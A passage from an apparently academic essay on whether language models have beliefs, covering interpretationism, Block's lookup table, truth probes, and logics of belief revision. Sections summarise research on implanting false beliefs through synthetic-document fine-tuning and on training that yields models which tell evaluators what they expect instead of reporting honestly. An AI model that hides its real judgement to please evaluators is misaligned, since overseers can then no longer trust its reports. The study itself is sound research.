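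One informal conversation is weak evidence, and in another trial the model put the wedding in Paris. But no text mentions Sally's holiday, so a sceptic can't predict what the model will write about it just by assuming that the model repeats what most texts about Balzac contain. The sceptic has to work out what follows from the claim about Berdychiv, and on a shallow theory that is most of what ascribing the belief means. Researchers can test whether ascribing beliefs predicts a model's answers better than simpler rules do.

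By this method a model has millions of beliefs, but Frankish thinks that it has hardly any desires. People answer questions because they want to inform or help someone, and he traces these desires to needs we have as living, social creatures, which a language model lacks. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys playing. Frankish similarly holds that a language model wants only to play what he calls the chat game, which requires replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On his view, everything a model writes is a single type of intentional action, a move in this game. It never asserts, advises or warns, even if its replies inform or alarm readers.

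Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, conclude instead that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, plans and intentions. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, then argue from reliable answers to knowledge and from knowledge to belief. Hofweber and colleagues use the example of the dictionary to reject this argument. To critics who deny that reliable answers show knowledge, Cappelen and Dever reply that we could hardly find out what other people know if we couldn't infer it from their answers, and a teacher would learn nothing from an exam. They also argue that answering is an action, and that actions come with intentions and goals.

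Frankish agrees with Cappelen and Dever that ChatGPT believes that Paris is the capital of France, but they disagree about whether it has literally told anyone so. Cappelen and Dever treat the claim that it has as an observation from which theorising should begin, whereas Frankish thinks the appearance of telling is an illusion explained by the model's training. Frankish holds that to have a belief is to show the right pattern of behaviour. Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as strong evidence of belief and take no position on what belief is. Schwitzgebel, unlike all three, makes consciousness part of belief in the full sense. Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside, and Frankish's version of the intentional stance does not require it.

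Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. We ascribe beliefs to dogs and not to refrigerators, and they would put our accuracy well above 99 per cent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, may have fooled some people, but not for long. But until recently, almost everything that could hold a long and varied conversation was human, so our success with dogs and refrigerators is weak evidence of how well we would judge a machine trained on human conversation. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which is a reason to give those judgements less weight. Cappelen and Dever anticipate part of this worry and answer that we don't just look for human bodies, since we readily ascribe minds to very strange creatures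 in fiction. However, a writer can make it true in a story that a creature has a mind, so fiction doesn't test whether our judgements are accurate.

Frankish allows that people have richer desires than chatbots because people's words are connected to so much non-linguistic behaviour. A different weakness of his view is that the chat game poorly describes the many systems that now use a language model to operate other software and carry out long tasks. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with other components so that they can plan and act, and concludes that all viable dispositionalist and interpretationist theories imply that these agents have both beliefs and desires. For plain chatbots the evidence is more ambiguous. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes experiments in which models repeatedly chose between two options and reported consistent preferences,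 so that a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. But a skilled player of the chat game would report consistent preferences too, so the preferences are evidence of desires only if they guide something besides the reports.

### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that behaves intelligently but doesn't seem to think. Its programmers have stored in it every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It can converse as well as a person for that hour, but it only looks up its replies. If it has no beliefs, then behaving like a believer isn't enough for having them.

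Some philosophers accept that such a machine would have a mind. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that something with the input-output architecture of a human brain can sustain a conscious, intelligent mind whatever its internal structure. Schwitzgebel points out that behaviourists and interpretationists would have to say the same even of a solid block of balsa wood, if it always behaved exactly like a believer. His own theory lets him avoid this conclusion for the lookup table, because the table presumably has no experiences. It could still have beliefs*, since its outputs could meet all the conditions.

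Cappelen and Dever have a simpler reply. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Block's machine likewise shows that conversation can mislead us about belief, which we already knew. To use it against language models, a sceptic would have to identify the feature that the machine lacks and show that language models lack it too.

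Block's machine seems mindless because it has stored every reply in advance, which a language model cannot do. If each word allowed just ten sensible choices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model can store only a tiny fraction of these conversations, so although it memorises some text, it has to produce most of its replies in another way. Block's example is therefore a strong objection to the claim that belief consists only in outward behaviour, but it gives little reason to stop using behaviour as evidence of belief. It also suggests that when we take conversation as a sign of belief, we tacitly assume something about how the speaker produces it.

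### The thermostat

A theory that ties belief to behaviour may also attribute beliefs to too many things. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold, so we could say it wants the room to be warm and believes it isn't. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some versions of interpretationism might credit even thermometers with beliefs, and Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that their criterion allows very simple creatures to have beliefs.

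As Frankish presents him, Dennett replies that we should never ascribe more than we need for prediction. A thermostat can't distinguish a room from a fish tank, so it doesn't believe that the room is too cold. At most it believes that something is too something. Dennett also thinks that any line between systems that really have beliefs and systems we merely find it convenient to treat as if they did is arbitrary. Yet he requires the intentional stance to give us predictions that we could not feasibly get otherwise. Anyone who knows how a thermostat is wired can predict what it will do, so by that standard it seems to have no beliefs, not even vague ones.

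A language model is a much better candidate, because we can't predict what it will say about Balzac from its design alone. But Dennett's advice about thermostats raises a difficulty for Frankish. If we shouldn't ascribe beliefs about rooms to a device that can't tell rooms from fish tanks, perhaps we shouldn't ascribe beliefs about Balzac to a model that has only ever dealt with text. We could say instead that it has beliefs about which sentences are good moves in the chat game. Frankish suspects that the two descriptions would yield the same predictions, and that on a shallow theory there is then no real difference between them. This is plausible for a model that only chats, but less plausible for the nursing-home robot, because we can predict which drawer it will open from a belief about where the pills are but not from a belief about sentences.

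### Why a believer has to be fairly consistent

Interpretationism ties belief to rationality because an interpreter predicts what a system will do by assuming that it will act sensibly given its beliefs. Suppose a model says that Canberra is Australia's only capital and, a moment later, that Sydney is. If we ascribe both beliefs to it, we can't predict which city it will recommend to a tourist who wants to see the capital, since either answer would fit. If its answers were like this on every subject, no interpretation would let us predict anything. An interpretationist would then conclude that the model had no beliefs, rather than many contradictory ones. Davidson similarly argued that a believer can make errors only if it gets most things right.

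On this view, consistency is partly a condition of having beliefs, as well as a standard for judging them. When a model contradicts itself, an interpretationist asks whether we can still make sense of the model. Whether the contradictions come from its training text matters to Hofweber and colleagues, but not to an interpretationist.

This requires much less consistency than a logician would demand. Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent, but nobody had trouble saying what Frege believed. A hidden contradiction hardly affects behaviour, whereas accepting a sentence and its negation side by side does. Contradictions can also be limited to certain topics, so a model with no beliefs about breakfast could still have beliefs about European capitals. Frankish admits that models sometimes give incoherent replies that defy interpretation, but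 he still credits them with beliefs on other matters.

Cappelen and Dever warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, yet no one doubts that they have beliefs. The warning is fair for isolated failures, but as a general rule it conflicts with their own method. If correct answers make it more likely that a system has beliefs, then incorrect ones must make it at least slightly less likely. We discount children's mistakes because we have so much other evidence that they have beliefs. For example, a child may refuse to answer a question because her imaginary friend told her not to, but she will still come to the table when she hears that dinner is ready.

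## The view that belief requires an internal representation of the right kind

Representationalists think a system believes Canberra is the capital of Australia only if some state inside it represents Canberra as the capital, and the system uses that state as a believer would. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, held that thinking is computation with sentence-like symbols in the head. On his account, someone believes it is raining when they have a symbol with that meaning in their "belief box", shorthand for all the ways beliefs guide inference and action. The same symbol in the "desire box" would be a desire for rain.

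This view implies that Block's lookup table has no beliefs about Canberra, because the table stores replies and has no symbol for Canberra that it reuses to work them out. It also implies that good conversation can't settle whether a language model has beliefs, since a model might give the right answers without having the right internal states, or have those states and give answers that don't match them.

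### Theories of representation

Fodor thought that beliefs must be capable of being true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. For example, people who want to stay dry and believe an umbrella will keep them dry tend to take one. *AI Wellbeing* describes a disagreement about which states could qualify. Someone who looks for states organised like those in human psychology may deny that language agents have beliefs, because their internal workings are so unlike ours. On David Lewis's more permissive version, beliefs are whatever states make the platitudes of everyday psychology true. An agent that writes "the pills are in the drawer" in a memory file, and consults the file before fetching the pills, would then fairly easily count as having a belief.

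A bare language model has no such file, so anyone looking for its beliefs has to start with its activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether these activations meet the main theories' conditions for representation.

According to informational theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that P if the probability of P, given the state, is 1. Others require only that the state make P more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the model's activations alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or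 empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

Carrying information is a weak condition, since tracks in the snow meet it too. The probe may also compute something that the model doesn't. If the activations recorded only the list of moves, a probe that had learned the rules could still work out the board.

Fodor's causal condition helps with this, because researchers can test it by editing a model's activations. When they edited Othello-GPT's activations to encode a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the model's predicted moves changed to match. A similar test works for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become the more probable word.

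The evidence is more mixed on whether these states interact as they do in ordinary reasoning. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face. The network first memorised examples, then switched to a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. But Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that language models can pass existing tests while their internal models vary in coherence. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the "reversal curse", in which a model handles "A is B" but fails with "B is A". This is awkward on Fodor's picture, because a thinker with separate symbols for A and B should be able to combine them in either order.

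Structural theories treat representations as something like maps, in which the relations between symbols mirror the relations between places. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples pairing names for reds with their numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then pair names for blues with their codes, which suggests that its representations of colour words already stood in roughly the right relations to each other. But structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because a map of one town with a regular grid of streets would fit another such town equally well.

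Teleosemantic theories also appeal to a state's history. They hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it has this function because selection favoured it for doing so. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies, so the state represents such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a form of selection, because it favours weights that reduce prediction errors. The toad's state doesn't represent survival, even though it helped toads to survive. Similarly, a state that improved a model's predictions by keeping track of where Burundi is could represent Burundi rather than text. This is a reasonable reply to Ruyant, but it doesn't answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a pretrained model might represent the world accurately and deny only that this would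 amount to belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They are much more tentative about whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. They think this depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the pursuit of goals explains them best. They consider the way models play games suggestive but not decisive evidence of the necessary planning. In the 2026 journal version, they add that the question about representation is primarily about the model, whereas the question about action is primarily about the chatbot that developers build on it.

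### How a truth probe works

A model could represent Sydney as the capital of Australia without accepting that it is, much as a person can imagine it. Researchers have therefore looked for a state that marks statements as true or false. The usual method has five steps:

1. Researchers collect statements that they can confidently label, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
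2. They run each statement through the language model and record the activations for its last word at one of the later layers. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activations for earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.
3. They give these activations, but not the text, to a probe, which outputs a number between 0 and 1.
4. They adjust the probe until its outputs are close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself stays the same.
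5. They test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did this with 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, to see whether the probe had found a general representation of truth. The probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, with an extra set of statements about capitals, and got similar results.

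But the original data contained hardly any negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore added statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of them true, so that guessing would score about 50 per cent. They tested some probes that had seen only the original statements on other subjects. They trained others on all the original statements, including the ones whose negations they would be tested on, and on negations from the other subject. The percentages of correct classifications at three of the model's sixty layers were:

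| Statements tested | Negations in training | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | none | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | about companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | none | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | none | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | about scientific facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

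A probe that ignored the word "not" would label a sentence and its negation the same way. If it labelled 82 per cent of the original facts correctly, it would label about 18 per cent of their negations correctly. The probes actually scored around 37 to 41 per cent on the negations, so they did not ignore "not" entirely, but they had clearly not found a representation of truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare this with an image classifier that was trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so labels a cow on a beach as a camel. More negations in the training data would probably help, but they think a more basic problem would remain. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth or falsity is beyond dispute. Nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists, so a probe could score very well by detecting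 any of these properties instead of truth.

### Looking for consistency instead of truth

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If a model represents one of them as true, it should represent the other as false. So they trained a probe to give the two statements values that add up to 1. Where p(x) is the probe's output for the activations that x produces, the consistency loss for a pair is

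L_consistency = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

Training makes this loss as small as possible. A probe could bring it down to zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added a second penalty for lack of confidence:

L_confidence = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The total loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all pairs. A probe that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on that pair. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 reduce the loss to 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce it to 0.0001. The method therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values however confident the model is, so even a successful probe would reveal at most the model's full beliefs, not its credences.

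Levinstein and Herrmann report that the probes built by Burns and colleagues were often more than 80 per cent accurate and were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true and still output that it was false. The probes were only 62.1 per cent accurate on GPT-J, the only one of the tested models with the same basic architecture as ChatGPT.

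When Levinstein and Herrmann tried Burns and colleagues' method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations, the probes achieved losses close to zero but accuracies of only 50 to 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest score possible for this method. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation. If it gives every affirmative sentence a 1 and every negated sentence a 0, the outputs for each pair add up to 1 and the loss is zero, whichever sentence is true. Burns and colleagues had anticipated this and rescaled the activations to hide which sentences contained a negation, but the rescaling didn't work on these data.

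Better rescaling might fix that, but many properties other than truth are also consistent in this way. For any statement, the probability that it is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is 1. A probe could therefore avoid both penalties entirely by tracking "true and commonly believed".

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

The same two philosophers responded to these failures in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They give practical reasons for looking inside a model. An economist can get people to reveal their credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in the network, which they can't do with a brain. The philosophers propose four criteria that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence,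 uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. A model's beliefs should help explain its success, and true beliefs generally do this better than false ones. A simple test is to run the probe on settled facts like "Paris is the capital of France" and their negations. Accuracy alone isn't enough because truth coincides with many other properties on settled facts, as Azaria and Mitchell's probe illustrates.

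Coherence requires the beliefs to be more or less consistent, or the credences to come close to obeying the axioms of probability. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the value a probe gives it, and the method should work for compound sentences too. For example, a probe should give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same value when the two halves are swapped. Researchers can test coherence even where nobody knows the facts. Nobody knows how many stars are in the Milky Way, but the number must be either even or odd, so exactly one of those two claims is true. But a consistent work of fiction is coherent too, so coherence can't distinguish what a model believes from what is true in some story.

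Uniformity requires a single method of decoding to work across subjects. Researchers can test this by training a probe on cities and trying it on plants or the sizes of numbers. Uniformity can't be enough for belief either, since a probe might detect the word "not" equally well in sentences about any subject. There is also some evidence that models lack uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates truths from falsehoods seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

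Uniformity seems to me the least secure of the four as a condition on belief.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives a pragmatic reason for requiring a model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. Without this uniformity, we couldn't use a probe to discover beliefs in areas where we had no labels. That would be inconvenient for researchers, but it wouldn't obviously mean that the model had no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that kept track of truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense.

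The last criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation in the way appropriate to belief when it computes its output. Suppose a woman's uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but her forecasts are not his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate forecasts that the model doesn't use.

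Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing the model's activations. Suppose a prompt offers two similar record players, for $50 and $75, and asks which one to buy to save money. If shifting the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity makes the model recommend the $75 one, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. But causal influence alone does not make a representation a belief, since models also use representations of grammatical number, which are not beliefs. It is also hard to say which uses are appropriate to belief without knowing what else guides the output, because an honest speaker and a liar can both rely on the same belief and say opposite things.

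### Implanting false beliefs

A probe for belief is difficult to check because researchers have no independent record of what the model believes. One way to address this is to try to give the model a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and measured how far each came to function like ordinary knowledge. Some claims were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtler, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest concerned recent events, from before or after the model's training data ended.

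They compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was a persuasive prompt, and the second directly edited selected weights. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web texts and 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call "belief depth". Part of it is generality. If a model has absorbed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, it should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Another part is robustness. They tested this by telling the model to reason from first principles, asking it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to compare the model's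 representations of the claim with those of true statements.

Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Prompting affected even indirect answers, but the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. The fine-tuned models kept most claims and often produced counterarguments. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons before it answers, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. In one case the reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but the model's answer was still 450°F.

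Egregiously false claims were more fragile. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. There may be no clear answer to whether this model believes the law, much as there was none for the child who half understands "Daddy is a doctor".

A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), describes how to make prompts more effective by training a model on synthetic documents while the prompt states the fact that each document assumes. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs still resisted push-back less well than those from ordinary document fine-tuning.

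### What the newer probes show

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on true and false statements of general knowledge and checked that the probes also worked on other collections of simple statements. After fine-tuning, the probes tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods. This partly answers the criticism of the earlier probes. A probe that detected only what is true and commonly believed should have classified the implanted claims as false, since they are neither. The probes therefore seem to respond to something about the model rather than just to facts about the world.

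However, the probes might be detecting what the model's training texts assert rather than what the model believes, since thousands of training documents asserted each claim. The probes also tended to classify a claim as true when it came only from a prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned such claims under pressure. A "true" classification therefore seems compatible with the model merely going along with the prompt. The main experiments include no separate accuracy figures for negated sentences, where the earlier probes failed, and they don't edit the direction that the probes found to see whether the model uses it.

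In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues tested whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but among the claims implanted by fine-tuning, they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even a successful probe may not be detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

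### Propositional interpretability

Even a perfect truth probe would show only whether a model accepts the statement we have just given it. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more ambitious programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to explain what AI systems do in terms of their attitudes to propositions, including beliefs, desires and credences. Its central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes over time. For a model planning a trip, the log might show that it has the goal of booking a flight to Australia's capital, judges that the capital is Canberra, and has a credence of 0.8 that there is a direct flight.

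No current method comes close to producing such a log. A probe detects only the property that researchers trained it to detect. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, can find features that nobody specified in advance, but these usually correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. For example, a list of active features could include "dog", "man" and "bite" without indicating who bit whom. Some models write out their reasoning, but the written steps may not match the computation that produces the answer.

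A thought log would also have to distinguish believing a proposition from wanting it to be true or merely considering it. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, since Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. Translating activations into propositions also requires a theory of what makes an activation mean one thing rather than another, and theories of representation disagree about that.

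### Training a model to report its beliefs

Developers could also try to train a model to say what it believes, instead of reading its activations. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this approach for questions about latent facts, which the people asking can't observe directly. They assume that the AI system has beliefs and represent them as a causal model of its environment. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to that model, and truthful if it is correct. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful.

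Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The system could learn to report its own best guess about the code, or it could learn to predict the engineer's verdict. Both policies get full marks as long as the engineer is always right. They give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code.

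The main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, and that the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in the training conditions. The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than one that is honest. A companion theorem is stronger. For almost all environments of a certain kind, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

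The framework also makes the developers' task easier by assuming that they and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. Real systems may satisfy none of these assumptions, so honesty could be harder to obtain in practice than the theorem suggests.

The paper's title is stronger than its result, though. The theorem implies that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, not that it will fail. It doesn't apply to a training method that favours honest agents for another reason, perhaps because they are simpler, although someone would have to show that they are. Nor does it cover methods that examine activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback during training. But training probes on statements that people have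 labelled leaves a similar ambiguity, because "true" and "what people would label true" fit the labels equally well.

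## The logical account: belief as a set of accepted sentences

Logicians usually model a believer by the set of sentences she accepts. They ask which sets of sentences a rational person could accept, and how her set should change when she learns something. They take no position on whether her beliefs are patterns in her behaviour or symbols in her head. Completeness, consistency and decidability are properties of sets of sentences, so this looks like the natural framework for asking whether a language model's beliefs could have them. But the standard theories describe believers who accept everything that follows from their beliefs, which neither people nor language models do.

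### Logical omniscience

Jaakko Hintikka founded the modern logic of belief with his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In his theory, someone believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world compatible with her beliefs. A possible world is a complete way things could be. In the tiny language about Canberra, the possible worlds are the four rows of the truth table. Someone who believes P, that Canberra is the capital, and has no view about the snow leaves open the two worlds in which P is true, so her beliefs are exactly the closure of P.

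If a sentence follows from others, it is true in every world where they are all true. Hintikka's believer therefore accepts every consequence of her beliefs and every logical truth, however complicated. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out the absurd result that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all its theorems.

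Real people miss much simpler consequences. Parikh cites a puzzle from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered wrongly. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer, 10 cents, would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The students could surely do this sum, so the right answer followed from things they already accepted.

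Contradictory beliefs are an even bigger problem for the theory. No possible world makes contradictory sentences true together, so someone who believed them would leave no world open. Every sentence would then be trivially true in all open worlds, because there are none, and she would believe everything. The usual logic of belief avoids this by requiring at least one world to remain open, so it can't describe a person with contradictory beliefs at all.

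According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka warned of this problem in the book itself, noting that a person may know one thing and fail to see that another follows from it. He suggested calling the denial of such a consequence "indefensible", without accusing the person of being irrational. Critics objected that this treats a limit of the person's mind as a fault in the claim. In 1978 Hintikka proposed instead that people treat some impossible worlds as possible because they haven't noticed the contradictions in them. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both replies fail, and that a third, due to Cresswell, works only if it becomes a theory of accepted sentences, the kind of theory that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

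Another reply separates explicit from implicit belief. In awareness logic, a person implicitly believes everything that follows from her beliefs, but explicitly believes only the part of it that she is aware of. This explains how someone can fail to believe a theorem she has never thought about. It doesn't explain the students who said 10 cents, because they accepted something that conflicts with their other beliefs, and an awareness condition can only remove beliefs.

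### Revising beliefs

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant theory of how beliefs should change in 1985, and people call it AGM after their initials. It represents a believer by a deductively closed set of sentences, called a belief set. The theory describes three kinds of change:

- **Expansion** adds a sentence, together with everything that now follows.
- **Contraction** removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what remains.
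- **Revision** adds a sentence and removes whatever would conflict with it, so that the result is consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls deductive closure an unrealistic but useful idealisation. Isaac Levi makes it less unrealistic by reading a belief set as what someone is *committed* to believing. On this reading, the students were committed to the answer of 5 cents even while giving a different answer. It is less clear that a language model has commitments. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that pretrained models are arational, the closure of the sentences such a model accepts is just a larger set of sentences, and the model does not fail at anything by rejecting some of them.

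Closure also causes problems within the theory. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. If a reliable source later says that Cleopatra did have a child, the reader shouldn't go back to believing in the son and the daughter. But "Cleopatra had a son" implies "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", so the reader's original belief set contained that conditional too. AGM contraction removes as little as possible and keeps the conditional. Together with the new belief that Cleopatra had a child, it implies again that she had a son. The belief in the daughter returns in the same way.

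Belief bases avoid this result. A belief base is a set of sentences that someone believes independently, and it need not contain their consequences. The conditional about Cleopatra was never in the reader's base, so it can't restore the belief that she had a son. Bases can also distinguish people whose closed belief sets are identical. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for steel and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same sentences follow from both bases. When the two men learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still thinks that she will vote for it, and Bob concludes that she won't.

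For language models, the most useful difference between belief sets and bases concerns contradictions. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence. If we represented language models by closed sets, any two models that contradicted themselves even once would have the same beliefs. There are many inconsistent bases, so a model with contradictory beliefs about the tides needn't have the same beliefs as one with contradictory beliefs about tax law.

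### Beliefs in fragments

David Lewis thought that a person's beliefs could be inconsistent as a whole even if each part was consistent. In *Logic for equivocators* (1982), he recalls believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three.

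Robert Stalnaker used fragments to explain why people miss consequences. Someone may believe P in one fragment and "if P then Q" in another, and come to believe Q only when she puts the two together. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop this into a decision theory in which one state of mind consists of many sets of credences, each tied to the conditions under which it guides choice. For example, a man who can type his PIN at a cash machine but can't say it aloud seems to have the information for one purpose but not for the other.

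A fragmented believer may still be logically omniscient within each fragment. Stalnaker's fragments are sets of possible worlds, so whoever believes the axioms of arithmetic in one fragment believes all its theorems there too. Something else has to explain why the theorems are hard to prove. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a second explanation, that thinkers are limited in how they process their representations. Both explanations seem relevant to language models. A model that gives the right date for a battle in one conversation and the wrong date in another looks fragmented, whereas a model that gets a sum wrong when it answers immediately but gets it right when it writes out a page of working looks limited in processing.

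Lewis treated inconsistent stories in a similar way. In *Truth in Fiction*, he says we should extract consistent fragments from an inconsistent story before asking what is true in it, because otherwise everything would be. A language model's training text is much more inconsistent than any novel, and we could think of a prompt as selecting a fragment of it.

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological and makes theories of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory. If our only reason for positing a new fragment is that someone behaved differently in a new situation, we have just described the behaviour again. The same is true of a model whose answers change with the prompt, unless researchers find something in its activations that corresponds to the fragments. Still, fragmentation alone can't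 show that models lack beliefs. Egan holds in *Seeing and believing* that people also have separate systems of belief that guide different parts of their behaviour in different contexts.

### The charge that the three properties do not apply

Many people who accept talk of a model's beliefs would still object to calling a model complete or decidable. They would say that logicians define these properties for theories, and that a language model is nothing like a theory. A theory has a formal language, whose grammar determines what counts as a sentence and what each sentence's negation is. It also has rules of inference, which determine what follows from what, and usually axioms to apply them to.

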